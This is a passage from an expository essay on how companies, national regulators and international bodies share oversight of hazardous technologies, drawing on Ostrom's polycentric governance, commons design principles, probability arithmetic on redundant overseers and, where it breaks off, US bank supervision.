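# Shared Oversight of a Powerful Technology: Companies, National Regulators and International Bodies

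## What it means to share the oversight of one technology

Oversight of a hazardous technology means setting rules for it, checking that people follow them and acting when they do not. One organisation rarely does all of this. An aircraft maker answers to the aviation authorities of its home country and of the countries that buy its aircraft. A company that trains a large AI model may answer to its own safety staff, a state government, a national government and the European Commission. Each of these is an oversight body, which is any public or private organisation that sets rules for a technology, licenses it, inspects it, investigates its accidents, punishes breaches or can order a stop. Scholars of city government, international relations and environmental management have studied what happens when several such bodies oversee the same thing, and most of the vocabulary for describing shared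 oversight comes from them.

### Six tasks and one plant

That definition contains six tasks: writing rules, licensing, inspecting, investigating accidents, punishing and stopping. *Regulatory framework*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for national nuclear regulators, lists similar functions: regulations and guides, authorisation, review and assessment, inspection, enforcement, and communication with the public. It has no separate heading for accident investigation or for stopping an activity. Both deserve one, because a body can easily have one power without another. Accident investigators often have no authority to shut anything down, and a regulator that can eventually fine a company may be unable to halt its operations immediately.

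Suppose a company makes pesticides at a plant on a river, five kilometres upstream of a border. If a storage tank burst, the poison would reach the drinking water of a city in the next country within hours. The company, the upstream country's regulator and a river commission set up by both countries might divide the work like this:

| Task | Company | National regulator | River commission |
|---|---|---|---|
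| Writing rules | Procedures for each tank and valve | Binding limits on storage and discharge | Minimum standards for both countries |
| Licensing | Prepares the evidence that the plant is safe | Grants or refuses the permit | Receives notice and comments |
| Inspecting | Daily checks by its own safety staff | Announced and surprise visits | Reviews the regulator's work every few years |
| Investigating accidents | Preserves records, writes an internal report | Runs the official inquiry | Sends experts from both countries |
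| Punishing | Disciplines staff | Fines, prosecutes, withdraws the permit | Publishes its findings |
| Stopping | Can shut down at once | Can order closure | Can recommend closure |

The plant is invented, but governments have agreed to a similar division. The *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* (1992), in force since 2000, requires the country where a plant stands to make the operator run it safely and demonstrate that it does. That country must also tell its neighbours about plants that could harm them, warn them without delay of any accident, and give people across the border the same chance to take part in the relevant procedures as its own public. If two governments disagree about whether a plant is dangerous enough to be covered, either can ask an inquiry commission for an advisory opinion. The convention doesn't give the neighbour the power to close the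 plant.

### How the bodies fit together

In nested oversight, smaller bodies do the direct work and larger bodies set limits for them, check them or step in. The regulator and the river commission are nested in the inspection row of the table, where the regulator visits the plant and the commission reviews the regulator's work. Mandates overlap when two or more bodies have authority over the same activity, whether or not one ranks above the other. For example, the mandates of the upstream country's environment agency and its labour inspectorate overlap if both can enter the plant and give orders. Real arrangements usually combine nesting and overlap. The political scientist Michael McGinnis argued in *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (2016) that overlapping jurisdictions rule out any neat nesting of units.

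Two of these bodies can be linked by delegation, in which a regulator lets the company or a private body carry out checks in its name. For example, the regulator might allow an inspection firm to certify the plant's tanks. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, proposed that scholars treat regulation in such cases as a relationship among three parties instead of two, adding to the rule-maker and the target an intermediary who supplies expertise or does the monitoring. The regulator gains skills it could not afford to keep on staff. But the inspection firm may depend on the plant for its income, and a regulator that no longer checks tanks will in time lose the people who know how to do it.

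A larger body can also check how a smaller body regulates, without inspecting the plant directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has signed agreements with 39 states, which oversee the users of radioactive materials in medicine, industry and research. These states handle nearly 15,000 licences, about 90 percent of the active ones, according to a speaker at a 2026 NRC meeting. The NRC reviews the state programmes at intervals. *Performance-Based Extension to Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program Review Cycles*, a 2026 NRC letter to the states, allows selected programmes to go longer between reviews. This arrangement covers many licences with few federal inspectors, but a state programme can deteriorate between reviews before anyone outside the state examines it closely.

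Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's approval instead of doing its own full examination. For example, the downstream country might let farmers buy the plant's pesticide because the upstream country has already approved it. This saves the cost of a second examination, but it also removes the chance for a second examiner to find what the first one missed.

Under parallel authority, each body can use its own legal powers without waiting for the others. The environment agency and the labour inspectorate could each close the plant, so its managers would have to satisfy whichever was stricter. They might also receive contradictory orders, for example if the inspectorate told them to vent a tank to protect the workers and the agency told them to keep it sealed to protect the river.

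### Many centres of decision

The best-known defence of arrangements like these began with American cities. In the 1950s many scholars saw the patchwork of municipalities, counties and special districts in a typical metropolitan area as an "organized chaos" and thought these governments should be merged. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the ideal behind that proposal, a government with one dominant centre, "Gargantua". They described the patchwork as polycentric, a word that "connotes many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

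Formal independence was only half of the definition. The three authors treated it as a question of fact, to be settled in each case, whether the centres act independently in practice or form a connected system. The centres might take each other into account as they compete, sign contracts and cooperate, or take their conflicts to some central mechanism. To the extent that they do these things, their behaviour becomes coherent and predictable and they can count as a system. People who use "polycentric" as praise tend to forget that ten agencies that ignore one another are formally separate centres but not a working polycentric system.

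Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to policing. Reformers at the time wanted to cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 percent. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) pointed out that none of the major proposals cited empirical evidence. The three researchers counted 1,454 agencies that patrolled, handled traffic or investigated crimes in 80 metropolitan areas across 31 states. Half of the agencies that patrolled had about ten sworn officers or fewer.

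Agencies that covered the same territory had mostly split the work, although the overlap looked chaotic on a map. A small town's force might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight and leave the rest of the night to the county sheriff, while the state police kept to the freeways and major highways. Few agencies did expensive specialist work, and only 83 ran crime laboratories for all 80 areas. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help outside their own territory. Ostrom and colleagues found very little duplication once they set aside the cases in which agencies took turns or coordinated.

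The evidence on performance also went against the reformers. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), reviewed comparisons of similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and two other cities. A large centralised police department had not outperformed smaller ones across several indicators in any of them. In the 80 areas, efficiency was higher where many independent forces patrolled, and also where a few producers supplied shared services such as radio and laboratory work. The findings therefore supported a mix of large and small producers rather than small ones everywhere.

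They also measured some things better than others. The typical municipal force of five to ten officers had one officer on patrol at ten in the evening for fewer than 2,400 residents, while forces of more than 150 had one for more than 4,200. But Ostrom and the same two colleagues warned in their summary report, *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), against concluding that small departments protected people better, because no one had yet shown what the extra patrols achieved.

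Sharing oversight of a hazardous technology is harder than sharing policing. Most of the harm from a bad police force falls on the people who live under it, and they soon notice. A badly designed plant may run for thirty years without apparent trouble before it poisons someone else's river. The police forces also worked under a common legal order, and 30 states let officers pursue a suspect across the whole state in at least some circumstances, while a downstream country's inspectors have no such right to cross the border. The sample also left out metropolitan areas with 1.5 million people or more and every area that crossed a state line, where one would first look for trouble between jurisdictions.

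These studies are also difficult to apply to safety oversight. The police agencies did well partly because they avoided duplicating each other's work, but two safety bodies may inspect the same valve on purpose, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. Whether this helps depends on how independent their mistakes are, which cannot be determined from studies of how police agencies divide up patrols.

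Ostrom went on to study shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, from which she drew her design principles for lasting institutions, and late in her life she turned to the climate. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she argued that a global treaty was a necessary part of the answer but that it was a mistake to wait for one, since cities, states and households could cut emissions in the meantime. Her argument is persuasive for emissions because the cuts add up, whoever makes them. Accident prevention often works differently, because if a plant explodes in one of ten countries on a river, the care taken by the other nine does not make up for it.

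### When nobody ranks the bodies

International bodies usually have no equivalent of the legislatures and courts that stood above American police forces. Political scientists call the resulting arrangement a regime complex. A regime here is a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures, normally built around a treaty. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

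Their example was the genetic material of plants, from a wild flower that might yield a drug to a commercially bred seed. For most of history anyone could use it freely. As biotechnology made it valuable, companies wanted patents and the countries where the plants grew wanted a share of the money. The rules that emerged lay in five places:

- a convention on the rights of plant breeders
- agreements under the UN Food and Agriculture Organization
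- an international network of crop research centres with its own gene banks
- the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property
- the Convention on Biological Diversity

Different groups of officials had negotiated the trade agreement and the biodiversity convention at different times. The trade agreement set minimum standards for intellectual property and the convention promoted the sharing of benefits, but governments had not agreed which rules should apply when the two conflicted.

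Raustiala and Victor expected governments to go forum shopping, taking each issue to whichever body favoured their interests. They also expected inconsistencies to arise where agreements meet, and negotiators to cover them with broad wording that left the solution to whoever had to apply it. They offered these as conjectures and explored them in a single case, which they called unusually intricate. That case was a dispute about who owns something valuable, so it is weaker evidence about how states behave when the issue is who keeps something dangerous under control.

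### Escape, reach and four questions

Forum shopping is one kind of exit option. An exit option is any way for the overseen party to leave an overseer's reach, such as moving, changing registration, withdrawing from a treaty or choosing another overseer. In the research on cities, exit was mostly a good thing, because residents who disliked their local services could "vote with their feet", as Ostrom put it, and a poor local government would lose them. Exit has a quite different effect when the party leaving is the one that is supposed to be under control. Wealthy people who escape into tax havens can keep enjoying what others pay for, and Ostrom thought larger units were useful because they make that harder.

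A scale mismatch exists when an overseer is responsible for a smaller or larger area or population than the technology can harm. The term comes from ecology, where Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) used it for cases in which the scale of management doesn't match the scale of the natural process, so the system works badly or loses some of its parts. Smog in southern California is an example. Around 1960 Pasadena had severe smog, but the air that carried it covered a far larger area than the city governed. County districts took on the job of controlling it, and when the counties also proved too small, the state government took a growing part. Cumming and colleagues argued that fixing a mismatch usually means changing institutions at more than one level, as happened in California.

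Four questions arise in any shared arrangement, whether it covers reactors, airliners, ships or AI models. The pesticide plant case suggests what an answer looks like.

1. **Who can stop the activity?** Stop power is the legal authority to forbid, ground, detain or shut down, as opposed to advising or reporting. At the plant, the company and the national regulator have it. The people of the downstream city depend on a government they do not elect.
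2. **Who can escape the overseers?** The company could threaten to move to a country with a more relaxed regulator. The upstream government could withdraw from the river commission.
3. **Do the overseers see independent evidence?** A regulator can work from the operator's information, from its own or from someone else's. If the regulator and the commission both rely on the company's gauges, one faulty gauge will mislead everybody. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure: several overseers miss the same defect because they rely on the same evidence, assumptions or people.
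4. **Does the overseers' reach match the reach of the harm?** The national regulator can close the plant but answers only to the upstream country. The river commission covers both banks and can close nothing.

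## Design principles from shared resources, and how far they fit a technology

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which economists call common-pool resources because many people draw on them, it is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that users could not organise themselves to protect such a resource, so they recommended government control or private ownership. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities that had managed such resources themselves and tried to identify what the lasting ones had in common.

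She worked mostly from case studies that other researchers had already written. She measured success, as Berge and van Laerhoven (2011) explain, by whether the resource system had survived over a long period. The survivors' rules varied too much to yield a recipe, but she found eight more general features, which she called design principles. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* summarises them roughly as follows:

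1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows where the resource begins and ends, and who may use it.
2. Fitting rules: what each user may take suits local conditions and matches what that user contributes in labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: the people who check the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them at least in part.
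5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its context.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The right to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to create their own institutions.
8. Nested enterprises: where the resource is part of a larger system, people organise its use, monitoring, enforcement and governance in several layers.

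An irrigation system is a simple example of nested enterprises. A river feeds a main canal, which splits into branches and then into ditches. The farmers on one ditch can agree whose turn it is to take water, and they will notice if somebody opens a gate early. But they can't decide how much water their branch should get, because farmers on the other branches have an equal claim, and they can't maintain the main gate on the river by themselves. So each ditch needs its own group, each branch needs a body to divide water among its ditches, and the whole system needs an organisation to run the main works.

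Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, note that many traditional irrigation systems have layers of this kind, which mirror the branching of the canals. In Japan's Nishikanbara Land Improvement District, for example, small groups of water users within the district help change their own daily operating rules. The upper layer can also be a government body. In northern New Mexico, farming communities have long taken their disputes with one another to outside courts, and agreements from more than a century ago are still the basis for how they share water.

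The principle requires layers of authority but doesn't specify what power an upper layer has over a lower one. A canal authority would satisfy it whether it could shut a village's gate or only advise the village. This difference is crucial for oversight of a hazardous technology because it determines who can order a stop.

### How the principles fared in later studies

Cox and his two co-authors gathered 91 studies published since Ostrom's book that evaluated her principles directly or indirectly. Most were about forests, irrigation or fisheries. Two coders separately scored each study's support for the principles from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive), and the team used the lower score when the coders disagreed. The average was 3.73, slightly below "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so much of the opposition came from argument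 rather than fieldwork.

Of the studies, 31 had examined the same conditions without mentioning Ostrom's principles. Their average was slightly higher than that of the other 60, although the difference was not statistically significant. Support for the principles therefore does not seem to come only from researchers who already liked them when they set out to test them.

The team then coded 77 individual cases. For each one they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether the conditions for each principle were present, leaving a blank where the original author was silent or ambiguous. They split three of the principles in two, which made eleven conditions. Their counts give the following success rates:

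| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
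| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

The strongest result is that, of the ten communities that failed despite having monitors, only one had monitors who were users or answered to users. In one forest in Nepal, for example, the villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In another, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no such role, and people were starting to take too much from the forest by the end of the study.

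Of the eleven principles, nested enterprises had the weakest evidence. It was the only one whose link with success was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent, mainly because 13 of the 20 failures also had nested layers. Nesting may still help, since 51 cases are few and "nested" covers arrangements of very different quality. But the weak evidence is a problem for anyone designing oversight at several levels, because this is the principle they would most like to rely on.

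All these figures are correlations, and the causes can run the other way. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once they saw the forest deteriorating. The coding also relied on the original researchers' judgement of their cases. Cox and colleagues recommended treating the principles as probabilities and left open whether the principles apply to systems much larger than a community.

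### Stern's version for global resources and technological risks

Paul Stern of the US National Research Council took up the question of size in *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011). He first described what the places behind Ostrom's list had in common. Each covered at most some thousands of square kilometres and had between a few dozen and a few thousand users. The users depleted the resource by deliberately taking from it and were themselves harmed by its decline. They shared a culture and institutions, and could learn from their mistakes because the resource recovered within a human generation.

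Global resources such as the climate differ on every one of these points. Millions or billions of people affect them, often as a by-product of driving or heating a house. Most of the damage falls on people on other continents or in later generations. The people involved live under every kind of political system, and the science is too difficult for most of them to follow. Learning by trial and error is also hard, because carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for at least a thousand years and there is only one planet to experiment on.

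Stern then went through Ostrom's principles for both global resources and technological risks. He dropped only the first, because drawing a boundary around the users of the atmosphere is meaningless. He thought rules could fit the resource in some cases. For example, governments could give emitters a forty-year carbon budget instead of a single-year target, which would suit a gas that stays in the air for so long. He kept graduated sanctions and low-cost conflict resolution unchanged, although he admitted that the parties may live in different countries or even different centuries.

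His rewording of the remaining principles matters more for oversight. He replaced participation by most users with meaningful participation by the whole range of "interested and affected parties". Monitors should be independent of the resource's users and accountable to everyone affected, because the biggest users are best placed to measure what they do and have a reason to underreport it. He also warned that local self-rule and nested layers can be counterproductive when lower-level governments or companies can shift their burdens onto others. Higher authorities may then have to restrict local freedom in some matters and support it in others, by providing knowledge and money as well as permission.

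He added four principles of his own:

- invest in science, partly with money from sources other than the users
- combine scientific analysis with broad deliberation, so that scientists also answer to the people affected
- plan for institutions to change as knowledge changes
- involve several types of institution, not only governments

Stern's rewording changes who has a say over the pesticide plant on the river. If the plant's "users" are the company and its customers, Ostrom's third and fourth principles produce an industry that writes its own rules and inspectors who answer to it. Under Stern's wording, the downstream city takes part too. That is clearly better for the city, but there is much less evidence for it. The 27 successes out of 28 came from places where the monitors answered to the users, so they don't show how well monitors perform when they are independent of the users and answer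 to a much larger public.

### Five ways for many layers to fail

Ostrom's 2010 article on climate change discussed five problems that having many centres of decision creates, mostly with examples from carbon markets.

**Leakage** occurs when a restriction in one place moves the activity somewhere else. Ostrom wrote that the European Union's emissions trading scheme may have shifted some chemical production to countries with looser rules, where factories still emit carbon and shipping the products back to Europe emits more. Leakage can also work through prices. If one region protects its forests, timber prices rise, and landowners elsewhere have more reason to cut down their trees.

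Inconsistent policies can discourage useful investment. A new technology for cutting emissions may suit the rules in only a few regions, where sales would not cover the cost of developing it.

**Inadequate certification** is a danger wherever money depends on a certifier's approval. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, awarded tradable credits to projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. Hired consultants had to validate the reductions. A review of 93 randomly chosen projects found that in most cases the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked, did not follow instructions and spent only a few hours on each evaluation.

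**Gaming** means meeting the terms of a scheme while defeating its purpose. Almost 30 percent of the credits in the same market came from capturing and destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerant gases. Manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from these credits as from the refrigerant, and some had apparently started producing HFC-23 mainly to be paid for destroying it.

**Free riding** was the simplest of the five. Many governments and companies were increasing their emissions with no policy to reduce them, while benefiting from others' cuts.

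Ostrom replied that some of these threats would exist under a global treaty too. That is true of free riding, and probably of gaming and poor certification. Her reply is less persuasive for leakage and inconsistency, which arise because rules differ from place to place. If anyone could enforce a single global rule, it would remove most of both.

All five can occur in safety oversight. Leakage is the exit option seen from the overseer's side, and the overworked consultants are an example of failed delegation. The HFC-23 case is more troubling because nobody had to falsify a measurement. An inspector could have correctly verified every tonne of destroyed gas while the scheme rewarded firms for making more of it. Similarly, a plant could pass every item on an inspector's checklist and still be dangerous in a way the checklist doesn't cover.

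### Fishers and manufacturers

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* gives three reasons to expect lessons from small communities to hold for international cooperation: many local and global problems are similar in substance, the underlying logic is much the same at both scales, and a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. Later papers, including *From Firms to Computation* (2025) and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apply Ostrom's design principles to AI.

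The claim about underlying logic is the doubtful one for a hazardous technology. In a fishery, each boat gains by taking too much, but all the boats lose if everyone does, so villagers have a reason to restrain one another. The owners of the pesticide plant have no comparable reason, because they can save money on tank maintenance while the risk falls mainly on a city in another country.

There is some evidence that this shared exposure explains much of the success in Ostrom's cases. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that each of her successful examples was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", and that this common feature was more basic than the design principles. Research that Cox and colleagues reviewed suggests the same. Among 48 irrigation communities in south India, cooperation was generally lower where links to towns or markets were stronger.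 On the coral reefs of Papua New Guinea, fishing communities close to markets had probably overfished the more valuable species. One explanation is that people who can make a living in other ways have less to lose when the resource declines.

Reputation can replace some of the missing exposure. Stern cites research on companies that follow costly environmental rules even when no regulator forces them to, because they want to protect their standing with customers and competitors. This works only if outsiders can find out what a company is doing.

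Villagers who share a resource can usually see whether their neighbours follow the rules. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water one section of land completely before moving on to the next, which saves water and lets anyone see who takes more than their share. Monitoring takes them almost no effort. By contrast, a factory's test results and maintenance records are out of public view and may be trade secrets. The company knows far more than its overseers and can often choose what to show them. Unlike the villagers, an inspector therefore needs a legal right to enter and to see documents, and enough technical skill to understand them.

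Shared resources and technologies also differ in how harm develops over time. A fish stock can decline over several seasons and recover after the village tightens its rules. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the burdens of a new technology tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective, so regulators are often trying to catch up. This also undermines Ostrom's measure of success. An irrigation system that has supplied water for two hundred years has shown that its institutions work, but an industrial plant with an equally clean record may only have been lucky so far.

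Graduated sanctions need adjusting for the same reason. A light first penalty is reasonable for a plant that files a maintenance report late, or for a farmer who takes an extra hour of water, since the damage is small and the farmer will be back next week. It is not reasonable when the first serious breach could poison a city. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) makes a related point about biotechnology and geo-engineering, where one group acting alone could deploy something with effects around the world. A fishery can tolerate a few cheats, but for technologies like these, overseers need the power to stop an activity before it causes harm, as well as a scale of penalties for lesser offences.

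### The complaint about power

Critics of commons research have long complained that it treats communities as harmonious and neglects who dominates them. Some accept that users should help write the rules but doubt that they do, because powerful locals or outside officials can take over a participatory body while leaving its procedures in place. Polycentric theory is open to the same criticism, because formally independent centres of decision can have very unequal money, expertise and political support. The regulator in the upstream country may have full authority to close the pesticide plant but hesitate if the plant is the province's largest employer.

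Stern gives more weight to power than Ostrom's list does. He notes that parts of the US coal and oil industries helped generate opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions. He also notes that global corporations can avoid many of the consequences of damaging a resource by moving to another jurisdiction. Because such companies can influence the evidence and choose among overseers, an organisation chart showing many independent centres would mislead readers about who is in control.

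Ostrom defended polycentric systems by arguing that larger units can step in against "local tyrants" and unfair discrimination, which a small community may be unable to handle, though she denied that such systems are a panacea. Cox and colleagues added that critics of collective choice don't expect bad results when people implement it properly, and that the empirical studies supported the principles much more than the theoretical ones did.

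The statistical reply doesn't settle much, because the coders recorded whether communities had managed a resource successfully, not how they had divided the gains. Setting aside every case in which the powerful have captured collective choice is also a weak defence of it, because capture is what a designer needs to prevent. Ostrom's stronger reply is that people can turn to a second body with its own authority when the first one fails them. That second body has to be able and willing to act, however. At Chilika Lake in eastern India, outsiders began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and the conflict escalated until four community members were shot in 1999. The national government then stepped in to mediate, but a study of the lake found that its mediation had not yet proved workable.

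## When several overseers catch more than one, and when they catch less

In his 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that organisations need spare capacity for the same reason aircraft do, although public administrators have usually seen duplication in government as waste. He began with a flight that developed a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, which Landau said was possible because the airliner was "a very redundant system". In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that a structure cut to the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors.

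How much a second or third overseer adds depends on who can order a stop, what evidence the overseers share, how hard they work and whether the company can choose among them. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect can be.

### One veto or three signatures

Suppose the pesticide plant on the river has a dangerous defect, and each overseer who inspects it misses the defect with probability q. If n overseers make independent mistakes and any one of them can close the plant, the defect gets through only when all of them miss it, which happens with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.2, a single overseer misses one defect in five, while three overseers all miss the same defect with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, or less than one time in a hundred.

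Overseers also close safe plants. If each of n overseers independently does so with probability f, the chance that at least one closes a given safe plant is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.05, that chance rises from 5 percent with one overseer to 14 percent with three.

If all three overseers must instead agree before anyone can close the plant, the defect gets through whenever at least one of them misses it, which happens 49 percent of the time.

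| Who must agree to a closure | Dangerous plants missed | Safe plants closed |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer working alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 49% | 0.01% |

In a hypothetical industry of a thousand plants, ten are dangerous. If any one of the three overseers can order a closure, they will almost certainly catch all ten but also shut about 141 safe plants. If all three must agree, they will shut almost no safe plants but miss about five of the dangerous ones. Requiring two out of three to agree catches more dangerous plants and shuts fewer safe ones than relying on a single overseer. This option is seldom available in practice because regulators with separate legal powers don't vote on each other's orders.

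Landau's spare parts protect mainly against failing to do something. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended the theory to cover errors in both directions and applied it to NASA and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. Requiring every office in a chain to approve a launch makes dangerous launches rarer and needless delays more common, while letting any single office approve it has the opposite effect. A proposal to add an overseer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether that overseer can block the activity or can block others from stopping it.

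If a plant could poison a city, closing it needlessly is normally a less serious mistake than failing to close it when it is dangerous. This favours letting any one overseer close it. But a company that often loses production to needless closures will press the government to weaken its overseers, and other companies will probably support it.

### Overseers who share their evidence

The figure of 0.008 assumes that the three overseers make their mistakes independently. Often they don't, because they read the same gauges or trained at the same institute. Suppose that with probability c they rely on the same evidence and in effect act as one, and that otherwise they are independent. The defect then gets through with probability

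cq + (1 − c)qⁿ

With c = 0.5, q = 0.2 and n = 3, this comes to 0.104, which is thirteen times the figure for independent overseers.

Adding overseers hardly helps. Even with a hundred, the miss rate cannot fall below cq, which is 0.1 here. Reducing c from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the miss rate to 0.056 with the same three overseers. Paying for one separate set of gauges may therefore improve safety more than hiring seven more inspectors to read the old ones. The same applies when aviation authorities approve an aircraft based on the manufacturer's tests.

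Extra people can even create a common cause of failure. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that every extra guard at a nuclear site raises the chance that one of the guards is working for the attackers, and that an insider can disable the defences the others depend on.

The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but among twenty he may make little difference. A larger force also has enough people to require two guards to be present wherever one alone could cause a catastrophe. Bunn's reply works less well for regulators, because it depends on the other guards seeing the attack. If the same false test result misleads all twenty regulators, they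 have nothing to alert them.

### Overseers who leave the work to each other

People who know that somebody else is checking may check less carefully. If two overseers each relax until they miss 50% of defects, together they miss 25% (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). One diligent overseer who misses 20% would do better. The pair does better only if each overseer misses less than about 45%.

Sagan called this social shirking. In his illustration, as Bunn describes it, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn objected that there was no public data on how much guards slacken, and that the result depends heavily on the assumption. He instead tried multiplying the other guards' effectiveness by 0.85 for each new guard, and then tried 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

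| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In all three versions, a second guard helps. A sixth is disastrous in Sagan's version but merely unnecessary in Bunn's. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, since many sites around the world employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe a handful is the limit.

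Bunn also gave reasons why adding guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. A regulator facing a powerful company could be in a similar position, and may find it easier to order a closure if a second authority is likely to back it. Bunn wanted to settle the question with data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already conduct. Regulators could run a similar test by planting known defects in test cases and recording which overseers find them.

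Sagan's third mechanism was overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Suppose the pesticide company trusts its three overseers so much that it lets twice as many defects arise. If the overseers share evidence as in the earlier example, they miss 10.4 percent of the doubled number. Slightly more defects then get through than if a careful company had one overseer with a 20 percent miss rate. Ghaffarzadegan tested all three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a generic security system in *How a System Backfires*. The results supported two of them, showing that common-mode error could make the system backfire and that shirking made matters worse.

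These models treat slackening as a fixed habit. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, instead lets agencies choose how hard to work. In his model, a political leader decides how many agencies to assign to a task, knowing that some may not share the leader's goals. A second agency insures against the first being hostile to the policy. But each agency is tempted to leave the effort to the others, so several can achieve less than one. This suggests making each overseer solely accountable for part of the job, although dividing the work loses some of the double-checking that was the reason for having two.

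### Overseers the company can choose

Suppose three overseers have miss rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If all three inspect the plant independently and any one can close it, the defect gets through with probability 0.008, as before. If a lottery assigns one of them, the average miss rate is 0.23. If the company can choose its overseer and wants to avoid being caught, it picks the most lenient, and the miss rate is 0.4.

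A shipowner choosing a country of registry makes this kind of choice. Owners may choose for better reasons, such as lower fees or quicker service, and then the outcome need not be the worst one. The outcome can also be worse than 0.4 if the two stricter overseers lose income and relax their standards to win companies back.

None of these probabilities come from measurements. Accidents at hazardous plants are mostly too rare to show how often each overseer misses a defect, and two overseers seldom examine the same plant under comparable conditions. The best measured evidence comes from American bank supervision. Thousands of banks have had two supervisors who graded them on the same scale for many years, and enough banks have failed to show whose grades were too generous. Banking is only an analogy, however, because it is not a technology and its failures cause financial losses rather than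 physical damage.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Since 1863, American commercial banks have been able to choose a national or a state charter (licence). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

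Examiners visit the bank, go through its loans, meet its managers and give it a rating from 1 (no concern) to 5 (in need of immediate attention). Bankers call this the CAMELS rating, after the initials of its six components, which include capital, asset quality and management. A bad rating raises the bank's insurance premium and can lead to formal orders. Examiners also use the visits to verify the bank's own quarterly reports, which provides some independent evidence.

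Comparing different supervisors' ratings proves little, since a risky bank may have chosen a lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying banks whose supervisors rotated. After a 1994 law, federal and state examiners alternated at most healthy state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Because the calendar determined who came next, regardless of the bank's condition, the researchers could compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks, using examinations from 1996 to 2010.

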